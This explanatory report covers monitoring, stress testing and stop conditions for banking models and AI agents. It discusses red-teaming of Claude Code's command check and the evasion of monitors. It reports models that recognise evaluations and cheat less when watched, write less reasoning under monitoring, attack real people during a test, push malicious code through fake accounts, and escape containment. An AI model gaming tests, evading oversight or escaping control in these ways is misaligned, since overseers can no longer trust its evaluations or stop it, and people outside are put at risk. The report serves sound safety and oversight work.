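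These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of them. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products.

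White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Article 14. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it concerns only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates.

The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so these articles will cover a lender's credit model but generally not a bank's system for screening payments for fraud. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A lender could give its staff the information and authority the article requires and still have them approve nearly all of the model's decisions.

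### Guidance for American banks

In the United States, three federal regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes one practice that corresponds to monitoring errors and another that corresponds to monitoring changing conditions. In "outcomes analysis", a bank compares a model's outputs with actual outcomes. In "ongoing monitoring", it examines whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. A bank that finds persistent deviations may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

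The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance leaves the method and frequency of monitoring to the bank, so it doesn't resolve what to do while labels are missing.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or software agents, so it would apply to a bank's statistical payment screen but not to the agent that settles the bank's disputes. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use the excluded systems.

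The OCC (2026) has since issued a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns generative AI and agents. Its 16 components include performance monitoring and human oversight, and it suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. By that standard, a simple program that can move money may need closer supervision than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework is meant to guide examiners' judgement, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly.

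State regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have taken a similar step. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. Examiners would learn more from a bank's missed-error rate, and from how it obtained the labels, than from a count of its drift alarms.

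## Stress testing before and during use

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has begun to affect real decisions. In a stress test, testers look for failures earlier by running the system under hard, rare or hostile conditions they choose in advance. An ordinary accuracy test uses a typical mix of cases, so a condition that affects one payment in 10,000 hardly changes the score, whereas a stress test may consist entirely of such payments.

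A stress test result applies only to the conditions tested. The payment screen's recall is 80% for ordinary frauds, but it would be only 10% in a stress test made up of deceptions in which customers send the money themselves. To forecast recall in actual use, the bank has to estimate what share of frauds will be these deceptions. If the share is 10%, recall will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10%, or 73%.

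Testers should set a pass mark before they start, because afterwards they can usually find a reason to dismiss a bad result. They also need to repeat the test on every new version, since models with the same accuracy can fail differently under unusual conditions.

### Testing on later periods

The easiest stress test to run uses changes that have already happened. The bank sorts its records by date, trains a model on the older ones and tests it on the newer ones. It then moves the dividing date forward and repeats the process, because a single split might test the model on a year when little changed.

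Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, split records of loans, trips and subscriptions chronologically. They trained on the first 30%, 40% or 50% of the days or months, kept the next 10% as a reference period, and drew up to 20 separate test batches from the rest. For loans, they tested only on the first 24 months of the remaining data. The dataset contained only loans that had already ended, so its latest months would have included only those that ended early.

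The training data also have to end early enough for their labels to be complete by launch. If a bank needs 30 days to confirm a fraud, a model launched on July 1 can learn from complete labels only up to June 1. A test that starts on July 1 and trains on all of June's frauds uses labels the bank would not yet have had.

Time-ordered tests can give much lower scores than random splits, as they did for the malware detector Drebin. But they cover only changes that happened during the test period. If a severe market shock occurs once in ten years on average, there is about an 80% chance that two years of test data include none.

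### Scenario tests with altered inputs

In a scenario test, testers alter the inputs of past cases with known outcomes and measure how far the score falls. The bank could delete the device field from last year's payments, multiply the amounts by 100, or double the share of online purchases.

The alteration has to reproduce the right cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls. If subscribers really are listening less, more of them will leave, but if a fault has replaced some activity counts with zeros, no more will leave than before. The inputs may look the same in both cases, but the effect on the model differs.

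Their method estimates a model's current performance before new outcomes arrive:

1. Take records from a reference period with known outcomes.
2. Use the data pipeline's own logs to find out what has changed, for example that age is missing from 60% of current records.
3. Delete age from the same share of the old records, and fill the gaps with the value that the live system uses.
4. Weight the old records so that features the fault has not affected, such as country, have the same mix as today.
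5. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

Testers can estimate how much a repair would help by repeating the last step with one fault undone. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the researchers' accuracy estimates for the streaming service's models.

| Simulated fault | Assuming no change | Weighting only | Weighting and reproducing the fault |
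|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 13.5 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Outdated values | 12.6 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Changed definitions | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error than the full method for the F1 score of loan models with missing values.

In a 12-week illustration with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to the harm it did. In week 6, many customer profiles failed to load, but repairing this would have gained little. In week 12, refreshing outdated activity data would have lowered the model's F1 score. In week 8, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and performance dropped sharply, but the method missed the drop. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause, and none of the changes they reproduced caused the same drop. Labels took 37 days to arrive, so an operator would have learned of the drop more than a month later.

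The researchers simulated the faults, and their main experiments assumed that the operator had identified each one correctly. The weighting also assumes that customers with the same unaffected features still behave as they did before, so it can't reproduce new concept drift. An operator can use the same steps before launch, but only with faults and customer mixes it thinks to invent.

### Red-teaming and the Apollo exercise

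In red-teaming, a developer pays testers to try to make the system fail. The developer and testers agree on what counts as a failure and how much the testers may know about the system. The testers then search for weaknesses, the developer repairs what they find, and the testers try again. Unlike a fixed set of scenarios, a red team can follow up on a partial success.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, stress-tested the automated check that reviews commands in Claude Code and that caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of successful attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the check, mainly by giving it more context, such as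 whether a code repository was public.

Apollo then tested the repaired check on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

If the held-out set had contained 1,000 attacks and the original check had missed 120, the repaired check would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, so about 78 would get through. A new test limited to attacks that had already succeeded could not reveal those 18, because a repair can only improve the score on such attacks.

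The held-out set also tests whether a repair works only against attacks the developer has seen. KataGo's defences did well against known attacks and then lost to new ones. The improvement on unseen attacks is therefore good evidence that Anthropic fixed something more general. It is weaker evidence about other attackers, because Apollo ran both rounds within two weeks and the held-out attacks may resemble the shared ones more than a criminal's would. Anthropic also does not report how well Apollo did with new attacks designed against the repaired check.

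Anthropic cautions that the 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so the precision of the figures is unknown. A held-out set loses its value once the developer has studied the failures in it, so the next round needs new attacks.

### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test starts from a disaster and works backwards to what could cause it. Suppose the bank starts from losing €1 million in one day to frauds that the screen missed. At €200 per fraud, the screen would have to miss 5,000 frauds, compared with 100 on a normal day.

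| State of the screen | Share of frauds missed | Frauds needed in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 20% | 25,000 |
| Facing the new deceptions | 48% | about 10,400 |
| Letting every payment through | 100% | 5,000 |

The disaster requires 50 times the usual number of frauds if the screen works normally, which the bank may consider implausible, but only ten times if the screen lets everything through. The bank then looks for events that could cause the screen to fail and fraud to rise tenfold at the same time. For example, a format change on a Friday evening might push every score close to zero, and criminals who test the screen with small purchases might notice before staff return on Monday. A list of separate scenarios could include a faulty feed and a wave of fraud without combining them.

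The Uber crash in Tempe also combined a classification failure, a programmed braking delay and a distracted operator. Testers who had started from the outcome "the car hits a pedestrian" would have had reason to consider all three together, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

### Stress tests by financial supervisors

Supervisors have long tested whether banks could survive a recession or a market crash, and at least one now plans to test for threats from AI. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering such a test. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that threats from advanced AI will form part of the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test, which examines how firms respond to cyber incidents and disrupted services. The Bank of England's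 *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains that more capable agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

This is a test of firms under attack or disruption. A bank could pass it even if its credit model had drifted badly, so the test does not replace the bank's own tests.

The central bank has also warned that autonomous agents at different firms could amplify market volatility and cash shortages if they respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). A reverse stress test could start from this risk and estimate how many firms' agents would have to sell at once to cause a crash. A single bank could not run that test well, because it doesn't know how other firms' agents would respond.

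### How much a clean record proves

Some failures are so rare that even a long test may include none. If a system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. That doesn't rule out a rate of one in 2,000, because a system with that rate would get through 3,000 trials without failing 22% of the time. At that rate, a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a day would have about 50 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 takes about 6,000 trials with no failures, or about 9,500 with one.

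Testers also have to notice the failures. If they recognise only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8*n*). This is why the programmer in the earlier example had to check 6,000 commands rather than 4,800.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against Claude models with the automated check turned on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper bound this puts on the success rate depends on whether the attempts were independent. If they all were, the bound would be about 0.4%. But an injection that fails once will probably fail again. If all ten attempts with each injection had the same result, the test would amount to only 72 trials, and the bound would be about 4%. The testers had also optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks optimised against the newer ones might do better.

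The absence of successful attacks with permission checks on is also weak evidence that the checks work. With the checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of three models faced all 720 attacks. The difference between two successes and none could easily be due to chance.

Drift weakens even a correctly calculated bound, because the bound applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Suppose a system passes 3,000 trials, and later 1% of its cases are of a kind that the trials didn't include. In the worst case, it fails on all of them, and the bound rises from 0.1% to

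0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

Ten times as many trials from the old period would lower this only to about 1.01%. The bank would learn more from a few dozen cases of the new kind.

### Unknown conditions and adaptive opponents

Testers cannot list conditions they have not thought of, such as the drop in week 8 of the streaming example. They don't need to foresee every cause, though, because many causes have the same effect on the data. A software update, a broken sensor and a new privacy law could all leave a field empty, and one test covers all three. Time-ordered tests include surprises that have already happened, so nobody has to imagine them. Reverse tests start from a list of disasters, which is usually shorter than a list of their causes. None of these tests covers a new link between inputs and outcomes, so an operator still needs to check some real outcomes after launch.

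Opponents also adapt to what was tested, so red teams should be free to adapt to the latest version and should test again after each repair. Recording how long the team takes to find a new weakness is also useful. If that time rises from two days to ten, the repair has made attacks harder, even though the team still succeeds.

### Models that recognise a test

A payment-screening system receives a list of numbers and can't distinguish a test from a real payment. A language-model agent, however, may detect a test from details such as an invented company name or an unrealistic file, and behave differently. Running more trials doesn't help then, because they all share the same flaw.

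*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网科技, in 96% of runs in one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

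A model may suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a narrower measure from Anthropic. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judging model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made behaviour better or worse.

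In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small experiment to test whether telling a model it is being evaluated changes how often it cheats. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a task chosen because models cheat on it, and peralice calls the results tentative.

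If models cheat less when they recognise a test, testing could greatly understate how often they cheat. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests, and cheats in 7% of those and 34% of the rest. Testers would measure a cheating rate of 9.7%, while the rate in real use could be 34%, or higher if the model already suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

AISI found no spontaneous attempts by two earlier Claude models to sabotage safety research, but says it can't rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested.

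Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks its targets are simulated, because it could be wrong and harm real people. In July 2026, during an AISI security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

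Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a task is a test. Apollo applies the same principle by using real coding sessions. Testers can also run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and report the difference alongside the score. Operators can also check a random sample of an agent's real work, where there is no test to recognise. Leaving these checks unannounced may give more accurate results, since OpenAI found that agents write noticeably less of their reasoning once they know they are being monitored, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

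## Stop conditions and what happens after a stop

A stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts or restricts a system when a stated event or threshold occurs. Operators who leave the decision until an incident may spend hours arguing over whether the alarm is real, because the disruption from stopping is more immediately obvious than the harm from continuing. During that time the system keeps running. A bank that discovers its refund agent has begun making mistakes, for example, will keep paying wrong refunds until somebody restricts the agent.

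A complete stop condition has five parts.

| Part | What it settles | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or threshold that starts the stop | Too many wrong refunds among the cases analysts check |
| Authority | Who or what may act on the trigger | Software acts at once, and the duty manager can also stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Scope | Which activities stop | New refunds, but not replies to customers |
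| Fallback state | What the system and the people around it do in the meantime | Disputes wait in a queue, and analysts settle the urgent ones |
| Restart test | The evidence the bank needs before the agent resumes | The agent's proposals match the analysts' decisions on enough new disputes |

Public debate tends to focus on how to stop a system. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that American lawmakers are pushing for AI "kill switches". European rules require that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system. Both measures leave open when to stop a system and what happens afterwards.

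### Full halts, reduced authority and single cases

The scope of a stop determines how much work moves to people. Suppose the refund agent settles 200 disputes a day and an analyst needs ten minutes for each. Disputes over more than €50 make up 30% of cases and 80% of the money.

| Response | Disputes for people each day | Hours of work | Share of the money the agent still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
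| Halt the agent | 200 | 33 | 0% |
| Limit it to refunds of up to €50 | 60 | 10 | 20% |
| Have it pass on the 10% of cases it is least sure of | 20 | 3 | Most of it |

Limiting the agent to small refunds removes most of the financial risk while taking away less than a third of its work. This kind of limit suits systems whose worst errors come from a recognisable kind of action, such as making a large payment or deleting a file. It helps less when small errors add up.

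Handing individual cases to a person is the least disruptive response, but the agent has to recognise which cases are doubtful. A rule that sent the payment screen's uncertain cases to analysts would have missed most of the new deceptions, because they scored like honest payments.

### A sequential rule for rising errors

A bank that wants to stop its agent when errors rise could run a statistical test after every checked dispute. Repeating an ordinary test this way increases the chance of a false alarm, as it does in drift monitoring. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s that accounts for repeated testing.

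Suppose the agent's normal error rate is 2% and the bank fears a rise to 6%. It keeps a score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After each wrong refund, multiply it by 3, because an error is three times as likely at a rate of 6% as at 2%.
3. After each correct decision, multiply it by 0.94/0.98, or about 0.96, because a correct decision is slightly less likely at the higher rate.
4. Stop the agent when the score reaches 100.

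The score is the probability of the results so far at a 6% error rate, divided by their probability at 2%. About 26 correct decisions offset one error. If the first five decisions are all errors, the score reaches 243 and the agent stops.

While the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × (0.94/0.98) = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1

If many banks ran identical agents at this rate, their average score would therefore stay at 1 however long they continued, even if each bank froze its score when it stopped. If more than 1% of the banks had stopped, their scores of at least 100 would bring the average above 1, because the other banks' scores can't be negative. So the chance of ever stopping falsely is at most 1%.

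If the true rate is 6%, the score tends to grow. The average change in its logarithm per decision is

0.06 × ln 3 + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.98) ≈ 0.0267

Dividing the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.605, by the average growth in the score's logarithm per decision gives roughly 170 decisions. The true average is somewhat higher because the last error usually pushes the score past 100. A bank could also limit the agent to small refunds when the score reaches 10 and halt it at 100. The score takes about 90 decisions to reach 10, and the chance of a false restriction is at most 10%.

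The rule takes much longer to detect smaller increases. If the rate rose to 4%, the rule would trigger after around 1,200 decisions. Below about 3.7%, the score tends to fall, so the rule may never trigger. The bank should therefore set the feared rate to the lowest rate that would justify a stop.

A long good record also delays a stop. After 1,000 normal decisions, the score is typically so low that a rise to 6% takes nearly 900 more decisions to trigger a stop. The bank can reset the score to 1 every month, but the 1% limit on false stops then applies to each month separately, so the chance of at least one false stop over five years could be as high as 45%.

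Above all, the rule depends on finding out quickly whether decisions were correct. If the bank checks a random sample of 200 disputes a month, 170 checks take nearly a month. If it instead waits 30 days for customers to complain, the agent will make 6,000 decisions after the change before the bank learns the outcome of any of them. At a 6% error rate, these include about 240 more wrong refunds than usual. A system that can do great damage in a day also needs triggers that don't depend on outcomes, such as a cap on the total it may pay out per hour.

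### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no such cap on its order router, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The American securities regulator's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes what happened on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new kind of order switched it on. The function relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight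 ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. The tool they were watching gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also lacked procedures for responding to such an incident, and it stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause.

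The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic stop at that point could have prevented nearly all of the loss, though such a low limit might also have interrupted legitimate trading, since the account held positions from several sources. Knight knew how to build such controls, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

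The SEC's order also mentions a simpler control, which compares the number of orders leaving the router with the number entering it. This check needs only those two counts, not a forecast or a later outcome. The rule Knight broke already required brokers to have controls on orders exceeding pre-set capital limits. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first enforcement action under that rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's summary, lists the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally among the order's lessons for brokers.

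### Market circuit breakers

Stock exchanges have stop conditions called circuit breakers. In the United States, trading in all shares halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20% closes the market until the next day. The fallback is simply not to trade, and the market reopens at a set time whether or not anyone has found the cause. Falls of 7% halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

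A market-wide halt gives people time to check prices and find buyers, but it can't single out a faulty program. The index rule was poorly suited to Knight's error because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so its effects on the index partly cancelled out. Exchanges also pause trading in a single share, but only after its price has moved too far from its recent average. On the morning of Knight's error, 37 shares moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them, and other investors had already traded at those prices. A broker's own limit can stop an order before it reaches the market.

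A published threshold can also change behaviour. Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it, which makes the halt more likely. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. It shut the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Many observers blamed the narrow gap between the two thresholds, which gave investors a reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the pause. Share prices were also falling for other reasons, so it is hard to measure how much the rule contributed.

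### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

A stop that hands individual cases to people can fail when many cases arrive together. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. The company acknowledges that some of the delays added to congestion.

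Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, and cars normally send eight a minute in total, so hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises this to 50 a minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes half an hour to reach a worker. A company could staff correctly for the average day and still have far too few workers in a blackout, because it assumed that cars would need help at different times.

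Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small and is now adapting them to its current scale. It eventually paused the service in the area, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. Parking at the roadside is a better fallback than waiting at a junction, because the car doesn't need anyone to answer it. Waymo is also giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of confirmation requests, but people will check fewer of the cars' judgments about junctions. This is the company's own account, which attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of failed lights.

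Systems at different organizations can stop at the same time if they share a cause. If several banks buy the same refund agent, one faulty update could trigger all their stop conditions on the same morning. If the banks also rely on the same agency for temporary analysts, it may not have enough for all of them, and fallback plans that would work for any one bank could fail. A supplier can reduce this risk by releasing updates to a few customers at a time.

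### Claude Code's return to manual approval

When Claude Code's automated command check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, the program returns to manual approval. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the user's systems. To take one of these actions, the user has to run the command personally or switch to another mode.

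The two thresholds detect different problems. An early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such mistakes were independent, the chance of it blocking three given harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest either that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the check has misinterpreted the task. At the same error rate, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty mistaken blocks, so that threshold mostly detects problems scattered across a long session.

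The fallback is weak because it hands control to the user, a less reliable reviewer than the check, when the agent's recent actions have looked unusually risky. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the check did, especially late in a session. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, since a user who has just seen three blocks knows that something is wrong and has not spent the session clicking through prompts, but Anthropic reports no catch rate for such users. An operator with more at stake could instead end the session and have someone else read the record before the agent continues.

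### OpenAI's halt system and pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal security evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a new stop rule. When monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule therefore calls for a stop even if the teams are still unsure what is wrong, whereas at Knight the router kept running while people tried to understand the problem.

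On September 20, a research model in a training environment without internet access contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That is five times the 30 minutes in the August rule, if the rule covered this alert. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until October 1.

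OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, released on November 18, sets out the company's revised safeguards. A central system called Control Room now connects all the jobs in which OpenAI's researchers run models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that the halt takes place in the shared computing system that produces the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The delay occurs because the system rechecks stored permissions only at intervals, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero.

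The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop. In September, nearly all of the delay came before that decision, so a faster switch alone would have saved little time. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which is the more relevant change. September's failure is a reason to test that automatic stop regularly, and OpenAI has published no figures on how reliably it works.

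Control Room also stops models' output if Control Room itself breaks down. Engineers call this design fail-safe, because losing the control system has the same effect as ordering a stop. It suits research jobs, which can usually wait, but a fleet of robotaxis that stopped in place whenever it lost contact with headquarters could block traffic across a city.

### When the fallback is worse than the fault

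Stopping a system is only as safe as the state that follows, and for some systems every available fallback does harm. Once the new deceptions had appeared, for example, the bank could either switch off the payment screen and let every payment through, or block them all. The table counts a wrongly blocked payment as one unit of cost and a missed fraud as nine, the ratio used earlier.

| Choice | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Total cost |
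|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty screen | 240 | 995 | 3,155 |
| Let every payment through | 500 | 0 | 4,500 |
| Block every payment | 0 | 99,500 | 99,500 |

The faulty screen does the least harm of the three, so the bank would do better to leave it running and add a restriction, such as a day's delay on large transfers to new recipients. A rule that restricts a system is also a stop condition, so this example is not a case against stop conditions in general. But operators should estimate the harm of each fallback before they choose a trigger. The comparison can also change during an incident. If a faulty data feed made the screen start blocking 5,000 honest payments a day, letting everything through would do less harm.

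### Stops that opponents can trigger

The 1% limit on false stops assumes that errors occur at random, but an opponent who learns how to make the refund agent fail can cause errors deliberately. If 10 of the day's 200 disputes were rigged to cause an error, the error rate would rise from 2% to nearly 7%, and the score would typically reach 100 within about a day. A criminal gang might want to force a stop if the fallback is weaker than the agent, for instance if the bank pays small refunds without checking them when the agent is off.

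Such a stop is partly justified, since an agent that ten people a day can fool does have a fault. But halting everything may be excessive for a few cheap errors. The bank can limit the stop to the type of dispute or the group of accounts involved. It can also choose a fallback stricter than normal operation, so that opponents can't profit from triggering it. Honest customers would still have to wait for their refunds, so a stricter fallback doesn't deter someone who only wants to disrupt the bank.

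### The cost of stopping

Operators have a financial reason to set triggers too high or ignore them. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls his company's six-week delay in training its next model very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

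These pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes accept the cost of stopping, but weaker evidence that stop conditions work under commercial pressure, because the companies chose most of the terms themselves at the time. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, finds that such policies commonly include conditions for halting development if dangerous capabilities appear before suitable safeguards are in place. But a company that judges for itself whether those conditions are met can interpret them in its own favour.

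The cost of false stops is easier to control. If a stop costs the bank €50,000 and the sequential rule starts afresh each month, false stops cost at most €500 a month on average. Raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 would cut that limit to €50, but the rule would take about 260 decisions instead of 170 to respond to a 6% error rate. The bank can compare the saving with the cost of the extra wrong refunds before anything goes wrong, when nobody has a failing project to defend.

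### People who have to take over

Many fallback states depend on a person who has had little recent practice or, like Uber's operator in Tempe, isn't paying attention. A fallback is more reliable if people have time to prepare, as when disputes wait in a queue, or if the system can reach a safe state without help, as when a robotaxi parks itself.

Where people must act quickly, the operator can hold drills. Once a quarter, the bank could stop its agent on an ordinary morning without warning the analysts and record how many disputes they settle correctly by the evening. If they settle 80 of the day's 200, the backlog would grow by 120 each day of a real stop, so the bank needs more staff or a narrower stop. A drill also tests the stop mechanism, so the bank could discover a broken automatic shutdown before an incident.

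### Deciding when to restart

People press to restart the system as soon as it stops. A period without errors after the stop doesn't show that the agent has been fixed, because a halted agent makes no errors. The bank can let the agent keep proposing refunds without issuing them while analysts settle the same disputes independently. It can then run the sequential rule in reverse. The score starts at 1 again, but each error divides it by 3 and each correct proposal multiplies it by 0.98/0.94. The agent may resume when the score reaches 100.

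If the true error rate is still 6%, the average multiplier is again exactly 1, so the chance that the agent ever passes is at most 1%. If the repair has restored the normal rate of 2%, the agent passes after about 245 disputes on average. Requiring 150 disputes without a mistake would be a worse test, because an agent with a 2% error rate would pass only about 5% of the time, and the bank would usually keep a sound agent out of service.

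The test covers only the kinds of dispute that arrive while it runs, so the bank also needs to know what caused the errors. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided in September to resume only after validating its fixes and doing further adversarial testing. It also decided to start a new training run rather than continue with the model that had reached the internet. After the July incident, it had reviewed research jobs one by one, and some resumed while others needed more changes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any run of this kind on their most advanced models.

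A gradual restart limits the damage if the evidence turns out to be wrong. The bank could first let the agent settle refunds of up to €50, with the original stop rule in force and its score reset, and raise the limit after a few hundred checked decisions. If the agent fails again at that stage, analysts will still be handling 80% of the money.
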